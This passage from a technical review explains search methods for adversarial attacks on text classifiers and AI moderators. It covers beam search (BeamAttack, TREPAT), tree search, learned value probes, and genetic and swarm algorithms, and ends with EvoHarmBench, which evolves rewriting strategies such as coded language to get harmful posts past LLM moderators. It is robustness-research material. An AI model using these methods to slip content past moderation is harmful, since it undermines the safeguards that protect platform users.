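| 10 | 93% | 531 | 0.58 |
| 20 | 100% | 1,334 | 0.56 |
| 60 | 100% | 7,152 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 100% | 16,500 | 0.63 |

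Going from 10 to 20 made the attack succeed on two more texts. Every attack succeeded at 20, so the extra queries beyond that only gave the program more successful texts to choose from. Going from 20 to 100 took twelve times as many queries and raised the automatic meaning score by 0.07.

The team also tried ranking the words with LIME, a tool that explains a model's decision by removing different combinations of words from a text and fitting a simple model to the resulting changes in score. On factual claims classified by BERT, using LIME with otherwise identical settings raised the number of queries from 733 to 5,520 and made the altered texts slightly more similar to the originals. On rumour threads, it raised the number of queries from 5,947 to 16,343 and lowered the success rate from 90% to 70%, so a better explanation of the original decision does not necessarily give a better order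 for editing the words.

BeamAttack's high success rates are less impressive because only 7% of the altered texts checked in the competition's human evaluation had kept their meaning. RoBERTa generates substitutes that fit the context regardless of the word they replace, so an antonym can fit as well as a synonym. Fazla and colleagues recommend filtering the substitutes for similarity and checking meaning at every step of the search.

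The top entry, *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024), combined several attack methods. Against the hardened RoBERTa classifier, it succeeded no more often than BeamAttack on any of the five kinds of text, but its altered texts were generally closer to the originals by automatic measures. Its developers did not publish the number of queries, so it's unclear whether it used fewer than BeamAttack.

### TREPAT

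A developer testing a classifier may accept thousands of queries per text, but a platform would probably notice an outsider making them. *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models* (Przybyła, McGill and Saggion, 2024) therefore presents an attack designed for a limit of 50 queries per text, based on estimates that social media sites allow between 10 and 100 posts a day. The method, TREPAT, uses a language model to propose natural rewordings before it queries the target classifier.

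TREPAT has four stages:

1. **Splitting.** The program divides the text into lines and sentences, and divides long sentences at punctuation where the pieces would have at least 60 characters. Small language models often leave out important parts when they rephrase long passages, while very short fragments give them too little context.
2. **Rephrasing.** A language model receives each fragment with a request for five alternatives that preserve its meaning. The researchers tried six models with between one and nine billion parameters. None was best on every task, so they chose OLMo, a seven-billion-parameter model, for its openness. Requests for a change of style worked best, with a more formal style for social media threads and a less formal one for the other texts.
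3. **Extracting changes.** The program compares each rephrasing with the original fragment, using a standard algorithm that finds the fewest additions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one into the other. It merges neighbouring operations into a single change. It discards changes that only add or delete words, and changes that affect more than two thirds of a fragment or one third of the whole text.
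4. **Combining changes.** A beam search with a width of five applies the changes to the original text. It ranks the variants by how far each lowers the original class's probability, and stops when the verdict changes. It never changes the same part of a text twice. If it runs out of changes, it takes the best variant so far and asks the language model to rephrase that.

In one example from the paper, the model rephrased a sentence about food prices, and the program extracted three changes: "rise of" became "surge in", "is resulting in" became "has caused", and "discontent" became "unease". These changes allow seven variants, and a beam width of five is enough to explore them all. The researchers chose that width because one rephrasing typically yielded about five changes.

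Splitting the rephrasings into smaller changes helps because a full rephrasing usually changes much more than necessary. A single change can also cover several words, unlike in attacks that replace one word at a time. TREPAT doesn't need a word ranking, which can use up the whole query limit on a long article before the first edit.

### TREPAT under a query limit

Przybyła and colleagues compared TREPAT with BERT-ATTACK and with the Zurich team's BeamAttack, which they ran with a beam of ten. They also tested a simpler version of TREPAT that submits whole rephrasings without splitting them into changes. These are the success rates against a BERT classifier with at most 50 queries per text:

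| Texts | Average words | BERT-ATTACK | BeamAttack | TREPAT, whole rephrasings | TREPAT, small changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda passages | 24 | 34.6% | 24.0% | 56.3% | 38.7% |
| Factual claims | 41 | 30.9% | 10.1% | 64.4% | 44.4% |
| Rumour threads | 320 | 5.3% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 14.2% |
| News articles | 709 | 0% | 0% | 30.0% | 18.5% |

BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack did worst on the long texts, where ranking the words takes the most queries. To test whether the ranking was the cause, Przybyła and colleagues ran a version of BERT-ATTACK that edits words in random order, without ranking them. Its success rate rose from zero to 11.0% on news articles, but fell from 30.9% to 16.8% on factual claims, where 50 queries are often enough for a ranking.

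Submitting whole rephrasings succeeded more often than combining small changes, but it altered the texts more. On propaganda passages, its successful texts averaged 0.54 for similarity of meaning, compared with 0.71 for the version that combined small changes. On a single score combining success, similarity of meaning and similarity of spelling, one of the two versions of TREPAT came first or tied for first in 15 of 16 combinations of task and classifier.

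Which methods scored highest depended on the query limit. At limits of 10, 50 and 100 queries, both versions of TREPAT had clearly higher combined scores than BERT-ATTACK and BeamAttack, averaged over all tasks and classifiers. BeamAttack's advantage appeared only at 250 queries. That is still too few for it to rank every word of an average news article, so its gains presumably came from shorter texts.

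This comparison somewhat favours TREPAT. BeamAttack's designers assumed unlimited queries, and Przybyła and colleagues acknowledge that reducing its settings was not enough to adapt it to a strict limit. Even the reduced version aimed for five successful texts before choosing one. The experiment supports using language-model rephrasings when queries are scarce, but it does not show that TREPAT's beam search is better than BeamAttack's. TREPAT also relies on exact scores, which most social media users never see. The researchers kept this requirement partly to make the tool more useful to platforms than to attackers.

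### A human comparison of the results

Two linguists compared 350 pairs of altered texts without knowing which method produced each text. Each pair contained one text from TREPAT and one from the strongest competing method for that task and classifier, usually a version of BERT-ATTACK. The percentages are how often the linguists preferred TREPAT when they chose one of the two.

| Texts | Closer in meaning to the original | More natural |
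|---|---|---|
| Propaganda passages | 64% | 53% |
| Factual claims | 66% | 40% |
| Rumour threads | 69% | 52% |
| News articles | 75% | 59% |

TREPAT did better on meaning for every kind of text, while the results for naturalness were mixed. When both linguists picked a side, they agreed on meaning in 75% of cases and on naturalness in 63%, compared with about 50% expected by chance. The small differences in naturalness are therefore weak evidence. The percentages for meaning are only relative, since a linguist could prefer one text even if neither kept the original meaning. The comparison also left out every text on which either method had failed.

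The linguists gave examples of some typical faults. BERT-ATTACK sometimes changed a name or a number, which can reverse the truth of a factual claim. TREPAT tended to repeat information already in the sentence. Its language models also replaced crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that no longer suited the text, though its limits on the size of a change filtered most of these out. Such euphemisms could be a larger problem in tests of toxicity classifiers, because crude or sensitive wording is often what makes a text unwanted.

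### Steering a language model as it writes

The attacks described so far start from an existing text, but beam search can also guide a language model as it writes a new one. The program keeps several unfinished sentences, and the language model proposes next words for each. A classifier scores the extended sentences, and the program keeps those with the best weighted combination of the language model's probability and the classifier's score. The probability keeps the writing fluent, and the classifier's score steers it towards a chosen label.

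ToxiGen, a dataset that Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues published in 2022, is an early example. They wanted training data that would help classifiers detect hate speech containing no slurs or obvious insults. Their method, classifier-in-the-loop decoding, gave a language model examples of either hateful or harmless statements and used a classifier's score to steer the output towards the opposite verdict. The aim was to generate hateful statements that the classifier would accept and harmless ones that it would reject.

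Steering does not require a list of substitutes, but it makes it harder to know whether the search has succeeded. When a search edits an existing text, the original label still applies if the edits preserve the meaning. A newly written statement has no earlier label to rely on, and steering it towards a harmless verdict may make it harmless in fact. Someone therefore has to judge whether the finished statement is harmful before counting the classifier's verdict as an error.

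The method also has to score unfinished sentences, which makes early pruning especially risky because a later word can completely change what a sentence means. The number of classifier queries depends on the length of the output. With a beam of five and ten possible next words for each unfinished sentence, a 30-word statement would take up to 10 + 29 × 50 = 1,460 queries. A developer who runs the classifier locally can make that many, but it is far above the limits that Przybyła and colleagues set for an outsider. Beam search also needs the language model's next-word probabilities, which some commercial services do not provide in full.

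## Rollouts and tree search

Greedy and beam search both rank a partly edited text by its current score. That can be a mistake, because the goal is to find the best text that further edits can produce. On the advert with three editable words, greedy search started with A because it lowers the spam score most at first, but the only pair that passes is B and C.

A *rollout* estimates what a partly edited text could become. The program completes the text by a cheap rule, for example by making random edits until it reaches the cap, and queries the result. It then ranks the partly edited text by the score of that completion, or by the average over several. Each first edit to the advert has two possible completions:

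| First edit | Present score | Scores of its completions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.62 and 0.65 | 0.635 |
| B | 0.80 | 0.62 and 0.40 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.85 | 0.65 and 0.40 | 0.525 |

B has the lowest average, so a search guided by rollouts would choose B, whereas greedy search chose A. In practice, nobody would compute these averages in full, because that requires querying every two-word variant. Suppose instead that the program runs one random rollout from each first edit. The rollouts from B and C each have a 1/2 chance of reaching the combination of B and C, and the rollout from A cannot reach it, so the probability that at least one rollout finds it is 3/4.

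The search ends when a rollout produces a text that passes the filter, because that text is a real result. In a board game, winning a simulated game does not win the real one, since the opponent may play differently. If the rollouts from B and C both fail, the estimate for B is 0.62, which puts it first or tied with A, so the program still has a good chance of starting with B.

Rollouts are less useful than in the advert example when a change to one word works only together with one particular substitute for another. Suppose a text has 50 words with 20 substitutes each, and the search can make at most five edits. After the first change, a rollout makes four more random edits, which include the right one with a probability of 4/49 × 1/20, or about 1 in 245. Most rollouts would therefore not show the value of the first change.

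### Monte Carlo tree search

Running the same number of rollouts from every candidate wastes queries on unpromising ones. Monte Carlo tree search, which AlphaGo used to play Go, directs more rollouts to the candidates that have done well so far. It treats the search space as a tree, with the original text at the root and an edited text at every other node. Each round has four steps:

1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the program moves from node to node, each time choosing the child with the highest value of a formula, until it reaches a node that it has not yet explored.
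2. **Expansion.** It adds one or more further edits of that text to the tree.
3. **Simulation.** It completes the new texts with rollouts and queries the results.
4. **Back-up.** It records the results at every node on the path back to the root.

The usual formula for selection is an *upper confidence bound*:

U(v) = Q(v)/N(v) + α × √(2 ln N(p) / N(v)).

N(v) is the number of rollouts that have passed through node v, Q(v) is their total reward, and p is the parent of v. For a spam filter, the reward could be the fall in the spam score. The first term is the average reward so far. The second, scaled by the constant α, is a bonus for nodes with few rollouts, whose averages are less certain. La Malfa, Wu and colleagues (2020) used α = 0.5 in *Assessing Robustness of Text Classification through Maximal Safe Radius Computation*.

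Suppose the first three rollouts on the advert all miss. The program completes A with B, B with A, and C with A, for rewards of 0.28, 0.28 and 0.25. It breaks the tie between A and B in favour of A, completes A with C, and gets 0.25. The average for A is now 0.265 over two rollouts, so its bound is 0.265 + 0.5 × √(2 ln 4 / 2), or about 0.85. The bounds for B and C are higher, at about 1.11 and 1.08, because each has had only one rollout. The program therefore moves to B, which has the highest bound, and B's one untried completion gets the advert through.

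In this example the bonus is several tenths while the averages differ by a few hundredths, so at first the search spreads its rollouts almost evenly. In a large tree, it therefore needs many queries before it can usefully compare edits. For a 50-word text with 20 substitutes per word, one rollout from each first edit takes 1,000 queries. La Malfa and colleagues keep the tree smaller by giving each word one branch and sampling its substitutes during the simulations.

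### Backing up the average or the best result

The standard method backs up the average reward, but a searcher needs only one text that passes, and the average can hide it. If 1 in 245 completions scores 0.40 and the rest score 0.80, 1,000 rollouts will include about four good ones. The best score is 0.40, but the average of all 1,000 is about 0.798, barely different from that of a useless edit.

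La Malfa and colleagues found that with many simulations, a single effective replacement hardly affected the average fall in the classifier's confidence. They switched to using the largest fall in each batch, which they say worked slightly better.

Using the best result also has drawbacks. The best result tends to improve with the number of rollouts, so it favours nodes that the program has already visited often, and one unusually low score can mislead the search if scores are noisy. The choice of back-up rule also matters less than the 0.40 example suggests. If the program stops at its first success, it only uses the rule to compare failures. The rule matters more when the search continues after a success, as in La Malfa and colleagues' method, which collects every successful text until it reaches a stopping condition.

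### Tree search on source code and text

Tree search is most attractive when single edits give no useful signal. Quiring, Maier and Rieck (2019) faced this problem in *Misleading Authorship Attribution of Source Code using Adversarial Learning*, which targets classifiers that identify a program's author from its coding style. One change to the code often does not move the classifier's score, so they argued that hill climbing, which judges each change only by its immediate effect, would not work. The same problem arises on Si and Zhang's plateau.

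The program has 36 transformations that keep the code's behaviour the same or nearly the same, such as turning a "for" loop into a "while" loop. From a selected node, it tries sequences of up to five transformations, queries the classifier with the results and adds the sequences to the tree. After a set number of rounds, it moves to whichever opening transformation has the highest average score and searches again from there.

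Quiring and colleagues tested tree search on 1,632 files by 204 programmers who had solved the same eight competition problems. They attacked two classifiers. Before the attack, a random forest identified the correct author about 90% of the time, and a recurrent neural network about 88%.

| Goal of the attack | Random forest | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong author | 99.2% | 99.1% |
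| A chosen author, with two samples of that author's code | 77.3% | 81.3% |
| A chosen author, without samples | 71.2% | 69.1% |

The tree search may contribute little to the near-perfect results in the top row. With 204 possible authors, the attack succeeds if the classifier picks any of the 203 wrong ones, whereas a spam filter has only one wrong answer. A few small changes, such as adding "include" statements, were often enough to mislead the random forest. Quiring and colleagues also tested the harder task of imitating a chosen author, using 380 pairs drawn from 20 programmers. The attack succeeded in more than two thirds of cases, and most of the successful attacks changed no more than ten lines of code in files that averaged 74 lines.

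Tree search can also help measure a text classifier's robustness. La Malfa and colleagues estimated the *maximal safe radius* of a text, the distance in the word embedding space to the nearest point where the classifier's verdict changes. Computing this radius exactly is NP-hard, so they computed upper and lower bounds. Any altered text that changes the verdict gives an upper bound, and they used tree search to find such texts. A separate calculation on the network's internals gives a lower bound, a distance within which no word replacement can change the verdict.

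The experiments covered convolutional and recurrent networks that classify film reviews by sentiment and news by topic, using 100 texts from each of four datasets. The results varied greatly with the dataset and the embedding. With one embedding, about 6% of the words in film reviews had a replacement, found by the search, that changed the verdict by itself. With another, about 97% of the words in short news texts did. These are shares of words, not attack success rates, because an attack on a text succeeds if even one of its words has such a replacement.

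The single-word results are a weak test of tree search. With only one edit, the tree has one level, and the program runs 1,000 simulations on each word, or 50,000 queries for a 50-word text. This is closer to trying replacements in bulk than to searching selectively. The method can also change several words, but its main filter checked only whether a replacement fit the grammar. In one two-word example, "horrible" became "gratifying" and "horribly" became "decently", which changed the review's meaning as well as the network's classification.

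For some film reviews and some small embeddings, La Malfa and colleagues used the lower bound to prove that no replacement of certain words, sensible or not, would change the classification. A tree search that finds no such replacement does not prove that none exists.

### A guarantee that needs unlimited time

Tree search has a theoretical guarantee. La Malfa and colleagues cite the standard result that the probability of choosing a worse option tends to zero as the number of rollouts grows without limit. If the tree contains an adversarial example, the search will eventually find it.

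*Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2017) relies on a similar result for image classifiers. It uses a standard algorithm to find the visually distinctive parts of an image and sets up the search as a game between two cooperating players. One player picks a part of the image, and the other picks pixels in it and sets them to their highest or lowest value. A rollout continues until the classifier outputs the target class or the image has changed by more than a fixed distance. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original, so smaller changes get a higher reward.

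This reward depends on the classifier's verdict and the size of the change, but not on the classifier's score. Rollouts can therefore be informative even if no single step changes the verdict, as long as some of them succeed. If they all fail, their rewards do not show which came closest to changing the verdict.

Wicker and colleagues gave the search one minute per image and report that it was competitive with existing methods, including some that used the network's internals. On some larger networks, it found adversarial images in under a second. They also prove that the search converges to the smallest adversarial change, so in theory, if a completed search finds nothing, the network is safe for that image. But they acknowledge that running it to completion may be impractical, so the user sets a time limit and the program returns the best result found by then.

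The guarantee does not say how likely the search is to have missed something when the time runs out. The selection formula shows how slow convergence can be. Suppose there are two first edits to choose from, and completions lower the spam score by 0.3 on average after one of them and by 0.1 after the other. With α = 0.5, the weaker edit gets about 50 of the first 1,000 rollouts, but only about 170 of the first million. If the weaker edit is half of the only pair that works, and 1 in 245 of its rollouts includes the other half, the search has only about an even chance of finding the pair in a million rollouts. (This ignores anything the search might learn deeper in the tree.)

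Querying every variant once gives a stronger guarantee than tree search's proof of convergence, because it ends after a known number of queries. But for a 50-word text with up to five edits, that number is about seven trillion. If a tree search fails within a realistic number of queries, the failure is evidence about the texts it tried, and the proof of convergence adds very little.

### Learned value functions

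A searcher who has already run many rollouts can use them to train a *value function*, a model that predicts how a partly edited text will turn out. The training data pair each text from the earlier searches with the results of its completions. In a new search, the program ranks candidates by the model's predictions instead of running new rollouts.

In *Value Probes*, Jao and Lampinen (2026) tested this idea on language model behaviours, such as flattery and blackmail, rather than on the verdicts of moderation classifiers. One language model, the auditor, converses with the model under test and tries to bring out a given behaviour. Another, the judge, rates each reply from 0 to 1 for how strongly it shows that behaviour. The possible conversations form a tree in which each node adds an auditor message and a reply.

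Each conversation s gets a training value that combines its present rating r(s) with the values of the conversations that continue it:

- average version: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (mean value of the continuations)
- best version: V(s) = r(s) + 0.9 × (highest value among the continuations)

At the end of a conversation, V(s) is r(s). For the advert, where r is the fall in spam score, the average version gives 0.44 for A, 0.45 for B and 0.39 for C. The best version gives 0.45, 0.55 and 0.50. Both rank B first, but the average version puts it only 0.01 ahead of A because the formula also counts A's present score.

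Jao and Lampinen's value function, which they call a Value Probe, is a weighted sum of the activations in one layer of the tested model, fitted to the training values. Activations are the numbers the model computes internally as it processes the conversation. Since the model computes them anyway, evaluating the probe takes almost no extra computation.

They used the probes to guide a beam search that kept four conversations, tried two new messages in each, and ran for twelve turns. They compared it with Petri, an auditing tool whose auditor follows one conversation at a time and can go back to an earlier turn. They also ran the beam search but chose at random which conversations to keep, which separates the benefit of the search structure from that of the ranking. The table gives the highest rating reached in an audit, averaged over 18 behaviours, for three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model.

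| Method | 4 billion parameters | 12 billion | 27 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petri | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random choice | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, average-version probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, best-version probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, language-model judge | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The search structure accounts for roughly 60% to 80% of the total improvement over Petri. Keeping several conversations added 0.15 to 0.24 even when the program chose among them at random, and ranking them with a probe added another 0.06 to 0.10. A capable auditor still proposed every message in the random version, so the equivalent for a text classifier would be choosing at random among sensible rewordings, not making random edits.

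Jao and Lampinen matched the two methods on tokens, the units of text that language models process, by stopping each Petri audit once it had used as many as the corresponding beam search. They counted the tokens of the auditor and the tested model, but not those of the judge that ranked conversations in the last row of the table. That judge needed 288 extra calls per audit, and the probes did about as well without them.

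The best version clearly outperformed the average version only for the smallest model, by 0.04. One likely reason is that each conversation had only two continuations, so their mean and maximum were close. The two versions would differ more on a text with hundreds of possible next edits.

Training the probes still requires rollouts, but these can come from a different model than the one under test. Jao and Lampinen ran rollouts on the smallest Gemma 3 model and fed the same conversations through larger models to collect their activations. Probes trained this way matched the larger models' own probes to within about 0.01. On a newer 31-billion-parameter model, they reached 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random choice. If something similar holds for moderation classifiers, a developer could run rollouts once, on an old or small classifier, and reuse them on its successors. An outsider could not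 use this kind of probe, because it needs the target's activations.

An accurate value function can still be useless for choosing edits. *Automating quantum circuit optimization with AI agents* (Crichigno and Flammia, 2026) gives an example from another field, in which AI coding agents wrote search programs. One task was to swap neighbouring qubits on a grid until every pair that had to interact had been adjacent at some point, using as few swaps as possible. An agent fitted a model that predicted the number of remaining swaps almost perfectly (R² = 0.99). Adding the model's main new feature to the search's ranking had no effect, because the feature measured overall progress and did not show which swap to make next.

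The same could happen with text. A model might predict quite accurately that long adverts are harder to get past a filter than short ones, and that a text with four edits left is more likely to succeed than a text with one. Neither prediction helps to choose between two edits to the same advert. A useful value function has to predict the differences between competing candidates correctly.

### The cost of rollouts

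The cost of a rollout depends mostly on how it completes the text. A random rollout can make all its edits at once and query only the final text, so it takes one query however many edits remain. A greedy rollout makes better completions but has to test substitutes at each step. For a 50-word text with 20 substitutes per word and a cap of five edits, the cost of judging first edits is:

| Basis for ranking a first edit | Queries per edit | Queries for all 1,000 first edits |
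|---|---|---|
| Its present score | 1 | 1,000 |
| One random rollout | 1 | 1,000 |
| 100 random rollouts | 100 | 100,000 |
| Greedy rollout with words ranked in advance | 80 | 80,000 |
| Full greedy rollout | 3,800 | 3,800,000 |

A full beam search with a width of eight makes all five edits in at most 31,400 queries. Every kind of rollout in the table uses more queries than that to choose the first edit, except the single random rollout, which is unreliable.

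A program can save queries by running rollouts only from the candidates with the best current scores. This partly brings back the original problem, because an edit that scores poorly now but could lead to better scores later may never get a rollout.

The record-holding program in Crichigno and Flammia's qubit task uses such a shortlist. It extends each partial solution with its two or three best swaps, continues each of these for 30 to 40 greedy steps, and keeps the six to eight that end up in the best position. On the largest grids, with the same starting arrangements, this beam search needed 14.5% fewer swaps than a greedy search, while a wider beam search without rollouts needed 12.1% fewer.

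However, the rollouts made each search take about ten times as much computing time. Within the 18 seconds allowed per problem, one beam search with rollouts did about as well as running many quick, varied beam searches and keeping the best result. The final program runs both. Comparing a single run of each method would have overstated how well rollouts perform for the same computing time.

Jao and Lampinen describe a possible compromise but have not tested it. The program would rank most candidates with a value function and run real rollouts only for those whose predicted values are too close to tell apart.

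None of the five studies compares rollouts with greedy or beam search on a moderation classifier with the same number of queries for each method. A fair test would have to use beam search's extra queries for a wider beam or for repeated runs with different random choices.

Rollouts look least useful under a strict limit, such as the 50 queries per text that Przybyła and colleagues set for TREPAT. That limit rules out one rollout from each possible first edit unless the list of edits is very short. If the list is that short, rollouts may be unnecessary. TREPAT typically extracts about five changes from one rephrasing, and a program can query all 31 variants they allow.

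## Evolutionary and swarm search

Evolutionary search keeps a population of edited texts and combines them to make new ones. Beam search does not combine texts, so an edit that helps in one reaches another only if the program tries it there too. Evolutionary methods are less common than greedy ones. In their survey, Roth and colleagues list two genetic attacks and one swarm attack, compared with eleven that rank words by importance.

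The search ranks its members by a number called their *fitness*. For the advert with three editable words, fitness can be 1 minus the spam score.

### The genetic algorithm

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, gave the genetic algorithm the form that later studies of text attacks have used. It works like this:

1. **Initial population.** The program makes 60 altered texts by mutating the original once for each.
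2. **Fitness.** It scores every member by the probability that the classifier gives to the class the searcher wants. If the fittest member gets the wanted verdict, the search has succeeded.
3. **Keeping the best.** The fittest member goes into the next generation unchanged.
4. **Selection of parents.** For each of the other 59 places, the program draws two parents at random, with probabilities proportional to their fitness.
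5. **Crossover.** The child takes each of its words from one parent or the other, with equal chances.
6. **Mutation.** The program changes one word of the child. It then goes back to step 2, and gives up after 20 generations.

Each mutation is a small greedy search for a substitute for one word. The program picks the word at random, favouring words with many near-synonyms, and finds up to eight substitutes in a word embedding. A language model narrows these to the four that best fit the surrounding words. The program then queries the classifier with each and keeps the best.

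Suppose the population for the advert consists of the three texts with one edit each. Their fitness is 0.30 for A, 0.20 for B and 0.15 for C, which add up to 0.65. To produce the pair that passes the filter by crossover, the program has to draw B and C as parents, in either order, and take the replaced word from each:

2 × (0.20/0.65) × (0.15/0.65) × 1/4 ≈ 3.6%.

Mutation helps much more than crossover here. If it replaces a random unedited word in texts with fewer than two edits, it can turn a child with only B or only C replaced into the right pair. This raises the probability of success to about 21% per child. Picking two of the three words at random would do better, succeeding one time in three, because selection favours A, which has the highest fitness but is not part of the answer.

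Crossover is more useful when several edits each help independently. If two parents have three helpful edits each, all to different words, one child in 64 inherits all six. But crossover can split up edits that only work together. If a text with two such edits is crossed with one that has neither, a child inherits both only a quarter of the time.

A child can also break a constraint that both its parents met. If a text may have at most ten edits, and two parents have each changed ten words with none in common, about 41% of their children will exceed the limit. Yoo and colleagues found that the original genetic and swarm programs did not check their constraints after crossover, so they added the check to make their comparison fair.

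### What the population adds

Each mutation tries up to T substitutes, so a search with p members and g generations takes up to about g × p × T queries. With 60 members and 20 generations, that is 24,000 queries at 20 substitutes per word, or 4,800 at Alzantot and colleagues' limit of four. This maximum does not depend on the length of the text, but in a longer text the same 1,200 mutations have to cover more words.

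Alzantot and colleagues tested their genetic algorithm on 1,000 film reviews of up to 100 words, changing at most 20% of the words. It reversed a neural network's sentiment classification on 97% of them. A simpler program that repeatedly applied the same mutation to a single text succeeded on 52% and changed more words. In a second task, the classifier judged whether one sentence follows from another, and only the second sentence could be edited. These sentences averaged nine words, which usually allowed only two edits. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 70% of them and the simpler program on none.

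These results show that a population does better than one text edited at random places, but not that it does better than a good greedy search, because the simpler program neither ranked the words nor compared them before choosing one. It presumably also used far fewer queries. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, the genetic algorithm often did worse than simple greedy methods.

A genetic search can use a fitness measure other than the classifier's score. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) describes one that needs only the classifier's label. It replaces random words until the label changes, restores original words wherever it can without reversing the change, and then runs the genetic algorithm. Each later step can therefore start from a text that already fools the classifier.

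### Particle swarm optimisation

Particle swarm optimisation was inspired by flocking birds and designed for continuous spaces. Each *particle* has a position and a velocity. It moves partly towards the best position it has found itself and partly towards the best that any particle has found. There is nothing halfway between two words, so Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, gave these terms new meanings:

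| Term | Meaning for a text |
|---|---|
| Position | One complete version of the text |
| Own best | The fittest version this particle has reached so far |
| Swarm best | The fittest version any particle has reached so far |
| Velocity | A number for each word, which sets the chance of copying that word from a best version |

A velocity v gives a copying probability of 1/(1 + e^−v), so a velocity of zero gives 50%. The search starts with 60 particles, each a copy of the original text with one random word replaced, and runs for up to 20 rounds. In each round, a particle may move towards its own best text, then towards the swarm's best, and then mutate. During the search, the probability of the first move falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and that of the second rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so the particles spread out at first and gather later. The probability of mutation falls as a text changes, and is 80% when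 a tenth of the words differ from the original and zero when half do.

The velocity of each word changes by the formula

new v = ωv + (1 − ω) × [I(own best, current) + I(swarm best, current)],

where ω falls from 0.8 to 0.2 during the search. According to the paper, I is 1 if the two words are the same and −1 if they differ. That would make copying less likely exactly where it would have an effect, so the signs are presumably the wrong way round. With the signs swapped, a word that differs from both bests and has zero velocity gets a copying probability of 60% at the start and 83% near the end.

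On the advert, the swarm at first has the same problem as greedy search. If each particle starts with one word replaced (A, B or C), the swarm best is the particle with A replaced. The particle with B replaced can copy A's replacement, restore the original B, or do both. None of these moves replaces both B and C, so only mutation can produce that pair in the first round. Once a particle with A and B replaced becomes the swarm best, the particle with C replaced can copy only B's replacement, which gives the successful pair.

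Zang and colleagues compared three search methods on BERT, using the same thesaurus synonyms for each. The greedy method, PWWS, ranks words by weighted saliency.

| Search method | Longer film reviews | Short film reviews | Sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 73.0% | 64.6% | 52.7% |
| Genetic algorithm | 92.9% | 78.4% | 56.0% |
| Particle swarm | 96.2% | 80.9% | 62.6% |

The substitutes mattered too. Zang and colleagues also used a dictionary that breaks words down into units of meaning, which offered more than ten substitutes per word instead of about three. On short reviews, this raised the swarm's success rate from 80.9% to 91.2%, a larger gain than from replacing the genetic algorithm with the swarm. (Two other combinations in the same comparison have identical results on all six tests, so at least one set of figures is probably a mistake.)

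Swarm search can require a very large number of queries. In Yoo and colleagues' version, the program scores every possible one-word change to a particle before sampling one as its mutation, which takes up to g × p × W × T queries. For a 50-word text with 20 substitutes per word, the maximum is 20 × 60 × 50 × 20 = 1.2 million queries, fifty times the genetic algorithm's maximum. Most searches succeed and stop well before reaching it.

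The extra queries come from this way of mutating, not from moving the particles. If the program mutated at random and queried only the result, 60 particles would need roughly 1,200 queries over 20 rounds, though the mutations would be worse. Zang and colleagues call their swarm more efficient than the genetic algorithm because it succeeded more often with the same number of rounds and members. If their program mutates as Yoo and colleagues' version does, that comparison leaves out most of the queries.

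### Language models as a source of mutations

A mutation can change more than one word if a neural network writes the new text, as in *Adversarial Black-Box Attacks On Text Classifiers Using Multi-Objective Genetic Optimization* (2020). Recent evolutionary searches use a general-purpose language model to write the new text, much as TREPAT does for its rewordings.

A language model used to mutate prompts may refuse or ignore the instruction, a drawback that substituting words from a thesaurus doesn't have. *ToxSearch* (2025) uses a language model to mutate and combine prompts to find ones that make another model write toxic replies. Perspective API, a content classifier, supplies the fitness scores and is not the target. The experiments record how often each kind of mutation or crossover produces nothing usable for this reason.

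A language model can also evolve a *rewriting strategy*, a written instruction for rewording texts of a certain kind, instead of the text itself. The program can then apply one strategy to many texts and average the results. A strategy that does well shows a weakness that extends beyond a single message, though it may still fail on some messages because it isn't tuned to each one.

### EvoHarmBench

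Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *EvoHarmBench* to test language models as content moderators. They collected 5,002 rule-breaking texts from Chinese shopping, social media and local-service platforms. The writers had disguised each text in some way, and all had escaped moderation until users reported them. The texts fall into five categories: pornography, abuse, spam, gambling and fraud, and advertising that diverts customers elsewhere. Moderation experts recorded each text's original meaning and type of disguise. The researchers then grouped them by similarity into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 texts.

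Each cluster has its own strategy, which the program tries to improve over twelve rounds:

1. A rewriting model applies the current strategy to every text in the cluster.
2. The moderator under test passes or blocks each result and gives a short reason. A comparison model, acting as a judge, rates from 0 to 1 how well the harmful intent has survived.
3. A reflection model reads the verdicts, reasons and ratings, works out what went wrong, and proposes a new strategy.
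4. The program adopts the new strategy only if its score on the same texts is strictly higher.

A strategy's score is the average of b × c over the cluster, where b is 1 if the moderator passes the text and 0 if it does not, and c is the rating for preserved intent. A rewrite therefore scores low if it passes but has become harmless, and zero if the moderator blocks it, however faithful it is. The resulting strategies included sound-alike substitutions, altered characters, and figurative or coded language.

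The search queries the moderator 13 to 25 times per text, depending on whether the program reuses earlier results, which is few by the standards of genetic algorithms. Each attempt also requires calls to the other language models. The search doesn't need probabilities from the moderator, but it uses the moderator's reasons, which an ordinary user would rarely see.

In the published results, a rewrite counts as a success if it passes and its intent rating is at least 0.5. As a control, Jian and colleagues submitted the collected texts without rewriting them.

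| Moderator | Passed without rewriting | Success after twelve rounds |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% |

Abusive texts were the hardest to get past these seven models, with an average success rate of 62.5%, and pornographic texts were the easiest, at 91.7%. The average success rate against six smaller models, including three that the researchers had fine-tuned for moderation, was 91.2%.

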